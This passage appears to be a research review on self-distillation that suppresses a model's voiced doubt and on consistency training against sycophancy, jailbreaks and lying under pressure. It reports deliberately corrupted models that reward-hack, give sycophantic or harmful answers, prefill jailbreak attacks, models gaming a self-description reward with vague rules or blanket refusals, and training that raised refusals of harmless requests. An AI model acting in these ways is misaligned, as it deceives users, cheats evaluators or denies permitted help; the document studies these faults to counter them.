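Training a model to reason without voicing doubt usually makes it worse at hard, unfamiliar problems, even if every example it learns from is correct. The clearest cases come from self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The copy rarely needs to express doubt, and the model learns to sound just as confident without having seen the solution. The same method can raise accuracy on narrow tasks that resemble the training problems. The loss of expressed doubt probably causes part of the decline on unfamiliar problems, but most experiments remove other reasoning along with it.

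### Why it might matter to write a doubt down

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often include phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) calls such expressions of doubt epistemic verbalization. Doubt voiced at this stage can still change the answer, unlike a confidence score stated afterward.

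The argument is that voicing doubt makes a model more likely to check its work, because each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a model wrongly gets 398 for 17 × 24 and its internal state carries some sign of the error. If it writes "So the total is 398", it will probably treat 398 as correct in the next lines, whereas the most natural continuation of "Hmm, is that right?" is a check.

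Written doubt plausibly has a larger effect than unspoken doubt, because models learn from a lot of text in which a check follows a question. Kim and colleagues go further and call unspoken doubt inert. That is too strong for a transformer, the design behind most language models, because later tokens also draw on internal activations from earlier positions.

The paper also proves that occasional doubt is enough to settle on an answer. Let H₀ be the initial uncertainty about the answer. If each step has at least a probability ρ of voicing doubt, and each doubt lowers the uncertainty by at least δ, then the expected number of steps to reach a lower level η is at most

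(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

With H₀ = 2, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is 1,500 steps. But the proof assumes that doubt is informative, which is the point in dispute. A model can also have low uncertainty and still be wrong, as in the example of the composer's birth year.

### What a doubt cue can repair

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Kim and colleagues took two Qwen3 base models' failed attempts at mathematics problems and cut each one off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. They then let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a short cue such as "Wait, is that correct?" The cue doesn't identify any mistake, yet around 15% of the failed attempts went on to reach the right answer.

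Some of those attempts would have recovered without a cue, since simply continuing also gives the model another chance. But when the cut came at 90%, attempts without a cue almost never recovered, while attempts with one sometimes did. The late cuts are therefore the best evidence that the cue itself helps.

Models also voice doubt unprompted, usually when their reasoning is correct. Across four reasoning models, an average of only 24.4% of these doubts fell on a chain of reasoning that was wrong, as judged by GPT-5. Kim and colleagues argue that such doubt is still useful because many errors never produce a visible contradiction. A false alarm may waste only a few hundred tokens, whereas an unnoticed error makes the answer wrong.

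Unfounded doubt can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, which a test on only failed attempts can't detect. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, applied a reconsideration cue to both right and wrong attempts. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%.

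The same study gives reason to doubt that spontaneous changes of mind help. When Qwen2.5-1.5B switched strategy partway through a MATH-500 problem, it was right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% when it didn't switch. Some of this gap arises because the model switches more often on problems that are hard for it. Comparing attempts at the same problem and adjusting for temperature shrinks the gap to about 8 percentage points.

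The remaining gap doesn't show that second thoughts do harm, because the model may voice doubt mainly when an attempt is already going badly. These switches also appeared in under 3% of the model's mathematics attempts, so the result may not apply to models that write "wait" dozens of times per response.

Kim and colleagues also tried to remove doubt by blocking nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", which lowered the scores of two reasoning models by around 10%. The block was only partly effective because the models wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead.

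Retraining did more damage. The team told each model to write solutions without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct ones. On the 2024 AIME competition, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 of 30 problems to 13. The size of the drop is uncertain because the original model's score ranged from 50% to 80% depending on the sampling settings, and the team reported the highest score. But all five models got worse.

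Voicing doubt is also quick to teach, at least to some models. Three Qwen base models improved by up to 2.6 times on the same competition after fine-tuning on 800 examples that contained "wait" an average of 77 times each. Other models got worse after fine-tuning on the same examples. The examples also contain good mathematics, which may explain part of the improvement.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

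Few developers would tell a model to stop doubting, but self-distillation can have that effect without anyone intending it. The ordinary KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model that sees the same prompt. In self-distillation, the comparison is with a copy that also sees extra information c, typically a worked solution:

loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the problem, y₍<t₎ is the response before token t, and the sum runs over tokens. In the on-policy version, the policy generates the response, and the copy, called the teacher, only supplies next-token probabilities. The update moves the policy toward those probabilities and does not change the teacher. This gives feedback on every token, whereas a correctness reward gives one number for the whole response.

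Suppose the policy has just made a slip, and gives "Wait" a probability of 20% and "So" a probability of 50%. The teacher can see a solution that goes straight to the answer, so it gives them 1% and 80%. For each token, the training signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the policy's:

- "Wait": ln(0.01/0.20) = −3.0
- "So": ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.47

Training therefore discourages "Wait", even though the policy needs to check its reasoning. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real responses, where the training signal penalized "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" and rewarded words such as "Given" and "holds".

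How certain the teacher sounds depends on what it sees. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve 100 difficult problems with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten markers of doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". The last column adjusts these counts for length.

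| Help given | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Solution rewritten by the model after seeing the full one | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from shorter responses, but markers of doubt also became about two-thirds less frequent per token. The model mostly stops expressing doubt when it has a full line of reasoning to follow, while the second row shows that a brief solution isn't enough to make it sound certain.

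Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible only raised the count from 8.8 to 31.4. Training with that prompt helped slightly, but the model still lost a lot of accuracy.

### What the policy loses

Kim and colleagues first tested ordinary fine-tuning on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They made two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view.

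| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Responses written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The confident responses were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000. They left out false starts, intermediate steps and checks as well as doubt. The table shows that a model can learn to reason badly from correct examples, but not how much of the loss comes from missing doubt.

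The team then tested on-policy self-distillation on about 14,000 mathematics problems, using an algorithm called SDPO. These runs used Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL. Accuracy fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and 15% on the easier AMC. GRPO slightly improved both scores. An AI judge counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response in the original model, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

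One AIME problem illustrates how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The SDPO model derived two conditions: the top row's digits must sum to 8, and each column's digits must sum to 9. It then dropped the first condition, calculated 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The GRPO model kept both conditions, checked several examples and got the right answer, 45. Kim and colleagues chose this pair of responses as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

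SDPO also lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. Self-distillation therefore acted partly as an entropy penalty, although its objective has no entropy term. GRPO does not usually raise entropy, but this version used clip-higher.

The teacher stayed fixed in these runs. When the team instead moved it 5% of the way toward the policy at each update, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further. At that rate, the original teacher's share of the weighted average falls by nearly two-thirds after 20 updates. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more confident policy produces a more confident teacher, which then makes the policy even more confident.

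### Penalizing doubt words directly

To test whether the missing doubt causes the lower accuracy, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with one change. They capped the advantage of the ten doubt markers at −0.5, even in correct responses. In the 17 × 24 example, a "wait" in a correct response would get −0.5 instead of +0.82, while one in a wrong response would keep its −1.22.

Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as with SDPO, but by less. This is better causal evidence than the self-distillation runs provide, because the reward still came from correct answers and no teacher had seen the solution.

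However, the test's list of penalized words omits phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the test may understate the effect of suppressing doubt. The list also includes "check", "might" and "likely", which have other uses, so the penalty may have disrupted ordinary reasoning. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would help separate this disruption from the effect of suppressing doubt. The test also covered only one model, and doubt was already a large part of that model's reasoning.

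### Where less doubt came with higher accuracy

Voicing doubt isn't necessary for every task. In chemistry, SDPO reduced doubt markers and shortened responses while raising accuracy above GRPO's. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the accuracy advantage with Qwen3-8B, which scored 41.3% before training, 68.9% after GRPO and 77.7% after SDPO.

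Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems in training and testing. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. A model can learn a reliable procedure for each type and apply it without hesitation. Competition mathematics more often requires the model to find a method, and the first one it tries may fail.

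Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and GRPO on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. But on separate competition problems, the SDPO models trained on the fewest problems did worst. Confident reasoning can therefore look efficient on a narrow training set even when the model does poorly on other problems.

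Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar loss outside mathematics. After SDPO training on chemistry, average accuracy on biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by 16.6 points, whereas after GRPO it rose by 1.6. SDPO training on the other three sciences also caused losses elsewhere, but training on tool use didn't.

SDPO's reported gains in programming depended on testing the model on its training problems. When Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems, SDPO lowered accuracy on the unseen half by 0.5 to 9.9 points across three models, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points. These results show that self-distillation generalizes poorly in these settings. They fit the coverage explanation, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern, so they don't establish that missing doubt is the reason.

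### Replications and a puzzle about the solution

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models with a related method, known as OPSD. All five lost accuracy on competition mathematics, by between 1% and 17% of their original scores. The team also varied the teacher for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
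|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| The model's own copy, with the solution | 30.8% |

The middle two rows differ only in whether the teacher had the solution. The frequency of doubt markers hardly changed when it didn't, but "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 uses per 1,000 tokens when it did. Distillation itself therefore didn't cause the loss.

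The self-distilled models did worse than the originals mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well or better. At 32,000 and above, they usually fell behind because the originals kept improving with longer reasoning. A developer who tests only short responses could mistake the loss for an efficiency gain.

The decline in doubt markers was small across the five models. Per 1,000 tokens, verification words such as "check" fell by 17%, hedges by 4% and backtracking words by 2%. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements don't establish a cause. They suspect that training suppresses choices between lines of reasoning more generally, and that words like "wait" mark only some of those choices.

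*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), from an overlapping Princeton team, reports that self-distillation lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME 2024 accuracy by 9.8 points when the model used its long-reasoning mode during training. When that mode was off during training and on during the test, accuracy held up. Training seems to do the most harm when it acts directly on the kind of reasoning that contains doubt.

In another group of results, the model improved more when its teacher did not see a solution. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off, using a teacher that had long reasoning switched on. Without long reasoning at test time, the model's average competition score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution and to 44.6% when it saw none. When the teacher saw a solution to a different problem, the score was 33.2%, almost the same as with the correct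 one.

So self-distillation can also teach a model to reason at greater length if the teacher reasons at length. The result with the wrong solution is harder to explain with Kim and colleagues' account, because the answer to one problem can't make a teacher more certain about another. Perhaps any finished solution in the prompt encourages a confident style.

Adhinarta and colleagues also show a response for which showing the teacher the solution barely changes its probabilities, but the policy wrote that response with long reasoning off. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* that, across three model sizes, showing the teacher the solution increased its divergence from the policy almost twice as much on responses with long reasoning as on those without. Kim and colleagues mostly studied long reasoning, so both findings may be right.

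Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether a teacher with the solution can detect mistakes. Given a response that already contained an error, it reached a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time, compared with 49% to 66% without the solution. But when asked whether the reasoning so far was correct, it detected only 13% to 26% of errors. It can apparently work toward the known answer without detecting the error, which makes it poorly suited to teaching when to express doubt.

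### Shorter reasoning that keeps useful doubt

The 24.4% figure suggests that some doubt is wasteful. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with long reasoning enabled, responses became shorter and contained fewer doubt markers, while accuracy on unfamiliar competition problems stayed about the same. The reward still depended on correct answers, so training did not favor dropping checks that helped.

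Kim and colleagues review several methods for compressing reasoning, which are also meant to save tokens without losing accuracy. One instructs the teacher to be concise instead of giving it a solution, and cuts responses on MATH500 by 57% to 59%. Another filters GRPO's samples by length and efficiency, which removes 46% to 85% of the length GRPO normally adds. Short reasoning therefore doesn't have to come from a teacher that knows the answer. But MATH500 is easy for current reasoning models, and savings there may not carry over to problems where a model's first approach usually fails.

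For self-distillation, the simplest remedy is to give the teacher less information. Kaur and colleagues found that giving it only the final answer did less damage than giving it a full solution, but also brought smaller gains under short token limits. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes giving the teacher a description of the problem's structure instead of a complete solution.

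Shen and colleagues go further and reverse the signal. Their method combines GRPO's reward with a term that pushes the policy away from the teacher that has seen the solution. It also caps the reward for tokens the teacher scores low, since those scores can be extreme. In the earlier example, "Wait" changes from −3.0 to +0.32 and "So" from +0.47 to −0.13, before weighting. The term switches off when the teacher's entropy falls too low, because otherwise nothing would stop the policy from moving away indefinitely.

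Reversing the self-distillation term beat GRPO on five models, by 2.1 to 11.5 points on average across mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.7%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 30.6% for GRPO combined with ordinary self-distillation. The advantage persisted when the model had 32 attempts per problem, so it didn't come from concentrating on fewer solutions. This is good evidence that copying a teacher that is given the solution pushes reasoning in the wrong direction. Doubt words may account for only part of the gain, because the reversed term rewards every token that the solution makes less likely, including ordinary steps in a different method.

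## Does training for consistency remove bad behavior or entrench it?

Consistency training can remove bad behavior or entrench it, depending mainly on the behavior it copies. If a model answers honestly until a user puts pressure on it, training it to give its unpressured answer every time makes it more honest. If the copied answer is already bad, the training can reinforce it. Researchers have used consistency training to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and lying under pressure. But in a large study of deliberately corrupted models, consistency training usually failed to reduce sycophancy and often increased it.

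### One question, with and without an opinion

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of wording it or of sampling a response. The developer chooses what to compare (f) and how to measure the difference (d). The loss is zero whenever the two sides match, even if both are wrong.

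Suppose the policy answers 408 to the clean prompt "What is 17 × 24?" 95% of the time, but to the wrapped prompt "My teacher is sure it's 398. What is 17 × 24?" only 30% of the time.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares outputs:

1. The policy answers the clean prompt, usually with 408.
2. The developer pairs that answer with the wrapped prompt.
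3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer given the wrapped prompt.

For an answer y, the loss is

L = −Σ log π(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₍<t₎)

If 408 is a single token, the loss starts at −ln 0.30 = 1.20. It falls to 0.05 once the policy answers 408 to the wrapped prompt 95% of the time.

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token, called activations, and never uses an answer. The software runs the policy on the clean prompt and stores the activations for the tokens that both prompts share. It then runs the policy on the wrapped prompt and trains it to reduce the mean squared difference from the stored values. If a layer represents the question mark as (1.0, 0.2) in the clean prompt and (0.6, 0.5) in the wrapped one, that difference is 0.125, and training moves the second pair toward the first.

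The position of the opinion matters for ACT. Most language models process text from left to right, so if the opinion came after the question, the words of the question would have identical activations in both prompts, and only later tokens could differ.

BCT is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, and ACT is a regularizer that a developer can use before or after a reinforcement learning stage. Unlike these two methods, majority-vote rewards enforce agreement through reinforcement learning.

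BCT can also teach a policy to ignore good information:

| Situation | Answer to clean prompt | Answer to wrapped prompt | What BCT teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is right and the user is wrong | 408 | 398 | 408 for both |
| Both are wrong | 398 | 398 | 398 for both |
| The policy is wrong and the user is right | 398 | 408 | 398 for both |

Developers usually have the first row in mind. The loss treats the third row in the same way.

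### Gains when the clean answer is honest

Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) and compared it with BCT. A research proposal reprinted in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, summarizes some of their results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Training on the model's own clean answers raised how often it avoided sycophancy from 48.9% to about 62%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Training on outdated answers that the model hadn't written damaged its abilities.

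Irpan's team also copied activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed a pressured one, which raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The model still seems to have had the honest answer available under pressure, since copying activations would not have helped if it lacked the answer.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests two more places to enforce agreement. One method matches intermediate values inside each layer's feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Both methods clearly beat BCT on sycophancy. The attention method had the largest effect on jailbreaks, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

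BCT did better on several other faults. It nearly eliminated Gemma models' tendency to write as if distressed after users repeatedly reject their work, while all three methods that match internal values made this worse. BCT also stopped "prefill" attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". The other methods had almost nothing to train on for these attacks, probably because the inserted words come after the prompt and don't change the prompt's activations.

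In a third test, the team gave a model harmless biographical facts about Hitler, which can lead it to adopt his persona and views. They trained the model to respond as it would without those facts, then tested it on 44 personas, 43 of which were not used in training. BCT and the feed-forward method both stopped the model from identifying as any of these personas, but the feed-forward method also made it behave worse with harmless personas.

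Chen and colleagues applied the idea to lying under pressure. They again used Gemma-2-2B, which might correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital but say Sydney when a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. They asked human researchers for remedies and had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for them. The best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to keep its own honest answer under pressure.

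The human proposal checks answers for accuracy as well as consistency. The model first answers each neutrally worded question several times, and the training data includes only facts on which those answers agree with one another and with a reference answer. This would exclude the composer's birth year if the model consistently got it wrong. The data also includes cases where the user pushes the model toward the truth, so that it doesn't learn to contradict every user.

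The agents' method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct a passage that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and then continue, and to accept one that gives Canberra. It therefore has to respond to whether the statement is true, not just to its presence. Other examples teach it to keep following ordinary formatting instructions.

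This method closed an average of 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on three tests of honesty under pressure. A model that started at 40%, for example, would reach 89%. The result was weaker in longer conversations, where an AI auditor invented new scenarios and graded the worst moment in each from 1 to 10 (worst). The top-ranked deception method scored 5.7, while one near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1.

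Scores for following precise instructions also fell by roughly 10 points. That drop was within the margin of error, but these scores fell for all ten faults the team studied, so chance is a less likely explanation. The method combines consistency training with explicit corrections, so its success can't be credited to consistency training alone.

### Seven methods on 108 corrupted models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, started with models that already behaved badly. They made 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault so that remedies can be tested on them. The base models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each organism had one of four faults:

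- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a math problem. It learned this from about 20 examples in which it confirmed answers that were right.

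They then applied BCT, ACT or one of five methods that produce new training examples from the model's own responses and end with supervised fine-tuning. The first of these five keeps the most probable of three responses, and the second keeps the response that a separate ranking model prefers. The third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. The fourth has the model revise its draft, and the fifth has it attach a score to its own response.

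| Fault | Average rate before | Runs where it fell, all seven methods | Runs where it fell, without ACT and BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) |

The last column subtracts the ACT and BCT runs from the published totals. Reward hacking fell in about half of the remaining runs. The sycophancy result doesn't depend on the ACT and BCT runs, but it counts runs with no change as runs where sycophancy didn't fall, which could matter for models that already agreed with users almost every time.

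(The paper reports 602 runs, while its totals by fault add up to 682. It seems to count 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, when each had 80.)

ACT and BCT had the largest effects. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
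| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT and BCT may also have badly damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model that can barely answer questions may stop exploiting tests because it is no longer able to. The sycophancy judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected", so it may have counted muddled replies as agreement.

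Damage to the models' abilities is a weaker explanation for the fall in emergent misalignment, because that test discards incoherent responses. The paper's MMLU averages by method don't match its averages by base model, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. Until someone repeats the experiment with models that keep their abilities, the 55-point drop in reward hacking is poor evidence that ACT removes the tendency to cheat.

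### Does picking the best response explain the results?

Several of the methods generate k responses, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove when this increases a fault. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows the fault:

η(s) = P( fault | score = s )

Picking the top response makes the fault more common if η rises with the score and less common if η falls. In either case, a larger k makes the effect stronger or leaves it unchanged.

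Suppose half of a model's responses score high, and 80% of those agree with a user's mistake. Among the low-scoring half, 40% agree. A random response agrees 60% of the time. With three responses, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the selected response agrees

7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75%

of the time. If both halves agreed 60% of the time, selection would leave the rate at 60% for any k.

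The proposition is correct, but it doesn't explain most of the results. When the team measured η, it varied by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest in most cases. In one 70-billion-parameter model, for example, reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56%. Generating a single response, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking about as much as generating several, and sometimes more.

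Africa and Mani conclude that fine-tuning a model on its own output matters more than which response the developer picks. As a control, they trained each model on its single most likely response, without scores or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may therefore come from ordinary self-training.

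The control lowered the average sycophancy rate by 0.7 points, while the five response-generating methods raised it by about 4 points on average. The team infers that scoring and selection cause the increase, but the cause is still unclear. Their inference is hard to reconcile with their own score curves, which were nearly flat for sycophancy too. Only one of the five methods was significantly worse than the control in a direct comparison, and sycophancy fell in just 30% of the control runs, slightly more than the 25% for the other methods. The control also always took the most likely response, while most of the other methods sampled more randomly.

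Another experiment used a separate reward model to choose the responses, as the developers of some Llama models did. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although it rose by just 1.5 points on average. So the problem isn't limited to models that judge themselves.

Earlier training also made a large difference. Across the five response-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in organisms made from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in those made from the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that ordinary instruction tuning protects against the increase, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't include ACT or BCT.

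Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which vary with the wording or the sample, and reinforces coherent ones. As evidence, they report that training responses from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this difference between models doesn't measure how stable either model's behavior is.

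The 70-billion-parameter models complicate this explanation because reward hacking rose in all ten of their runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently, which would fit the theory, but they proposed this only after seeing the result. A useful test would be to measure how stable a fault is before training and use that to predict whether it will grow. The study doesn't cover scheming, so it can't show whether deception is stable enough to survive training.

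### Why the two sets of results differ

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers used as training targets. The models that Irpan and colleagues trained usually answered clean prompts honestly, so consistency training taught them to answer pressured prompts honestly too. The sycophancy organisms were already sycophantic, so their target answers often were as well.

One of Gautam and colleagues' experiments supports this. They trained models on harmful examples with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told the models to behave that way. Afterward, the models behaved badly with that prompt. Although these models had also been corrupted, they still produced good responses without the prompt, which BCT used as targets. This nearly eliminated the bad behavior, even when the team reworded the prompt.

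The explanation is less convincing for ACT and BCT in the UK study. The clean prompt in the published sycophancy example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The model's answer should therefore have been a usable target unless earlier training had damaged its mathematical ability.

The software also compared the two prompts over the part they share at the end, but the clean example ends with the two numbers and the wrapped one ends with "Is this right?", so it isn't clear which words the training was matching. The appendix gives a BCT loss that matches next-token probabilities over this shared part, whereas the main text describes ordinary fine-tuning on the clean answer. The rise in sycophancy under ACT and BCT could therefore come from poorly lined-up prompts or general damage to the model, as well as from bad targets.

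A direct test would be to train the same sycophantic models separately on two sets of targets, one made of their own answers and one containing only answers checked for correctness. If bad targets are the cause, only the first set should increase sycophancy.

### Rewarding a model for describing itself accurately

Another kind of consistency is between what a model claims about itself and what it does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains for this with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm similar to GRPO. The model writes a rule, such as when it will refuse a request, and separately responds to a request. The reward depends on whether the response matches the rule. The developer can update the rule to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the rule, or both.

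Their first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They trained a model to produce flips for every coin but told it the chances for only half of them. The model then had to state the chances for 40 of the others. Its reward was the log-probability of its own flips under the number it stated. If it produced three heads and one tail, stating 70% would give a reward of 3 ln 0.7 + ln 0.3 = −2.27, while stating 50% would give −2.77.

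On ten coins left out of consistency training, the fit between the stated chances and the model's own flips had an R² of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model taught the true chances for all but those ten coins scored 0.62, so training for consistency worked about as well as teaching the true chances.

A model that states a 70% chance of heads and produces heads 70% of the time is consistent in this sense, even though its flips vary. But it matters whether training changes the stated probability or the flips. If the team had fixed the stated probability at 70% and used the same reward to train the flips, the highest-scoring sequence would have been all heads, much like the collapse under other rewards for certainty.

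In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a safety rule describing how it handled a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and a jury of AI judges scored whether its responses followed the rule. The team then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They also had another model predict refusals with and without the rule, and calculated what share of its errors the rule removed.

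| What training updated | Harmful requests that succeeded | Prediction errors removed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | −9% |
| Rules only | somewhat below 15% | 81% |
| Behavior only | 0.5% | −29% |
| Both | 3.5% | 66% |

A negative figure means reading the rule made the predictions worse. Updating only the rules made them describe the model's behavior accurately, while updating only the behavior made the model safer but harder to predict from the rules it wrote. Behavior training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

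Some of the safety gain may have little to do with self-consistency. In a comparison run, the judge scored responses without seeing the model's rule. The resulting model did slightly better than the behavior-trained one on a separate test of whether models refused when their own rules implied they should. So an ordinary AI judge may be enough to improve behavior, and the clearest benefit of Self-CTRL is more accurate descriptions.

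A model can also easily game this method. For example, a model that refuses every request and says that it does is perfectly consistent. Models often drifted toward a rule as vague as "be safe", which fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues countered these problems by asking for specific rules, penalizing needless refusals, continuing ordinary instruction training and limiting drift from the original model. Their judges also reasoned from different ethical theories, so they would tend to disagree when applying a vague rule. Because of these safeguards, the results can't be credited to the consistency reward alone.

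### Should developers optimize for self-consistency?

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, argues that developers should make self-consistency a general training objective. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that are visible only when responses are compared. If a user confidently suggests 398 and the model accepts it, the reply may look reasonable by itself, but the problem is obvious beside the same model's answer of 408 to the question without the suggestion.

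The proposal is to train a model to give the same answer to reworded questions and, when an answer should change, to change related answers with it. If the model now gives the composer's birth year as 1874, it should also stop answering that he was alive in 1872. An entropy penalty wouldn't fix this contradiction, because a model could give both answers every time without any variation.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues answer three practical objections. One is that their proposal only moves the difficulty, because someone must still define which responses count as consistent. They reply that noticing a conflict between two answers is easier than writing consistent ones from scratch. That is plausible, but noticing a conflict doesn't show which answer to keep. They also describe consistency training as constraining behavior that a model can already produce, which offers little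 protection if the model mostly produces bad behavior. They acknowledge the UK study's sycophancy result but don't explain how a developer would avoid it.

Another objection is that a model could achieve consistency with useless answers, as happened with "be safe". The paper recommends combining consistency with rewards for helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far the model can drift. Both are sensible, though limiting drift also preserves the model's original faults.

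Consistency could also make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context. Pres and colleagues call this an open question and don't propose making models perfectly consistent. They argue that in high-stakes work, a model that reliably explains its own behavior could be worth some loss of accuracy. How much accuracy developers would have to give up is still unknown. In the Self-CTRL safety experiment, MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original model's, but a multiple-choice exam wouldn't show whether the model had become less likely to adapt to a user's situation.

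## Can a stability penalty tell honest doubt from deception?

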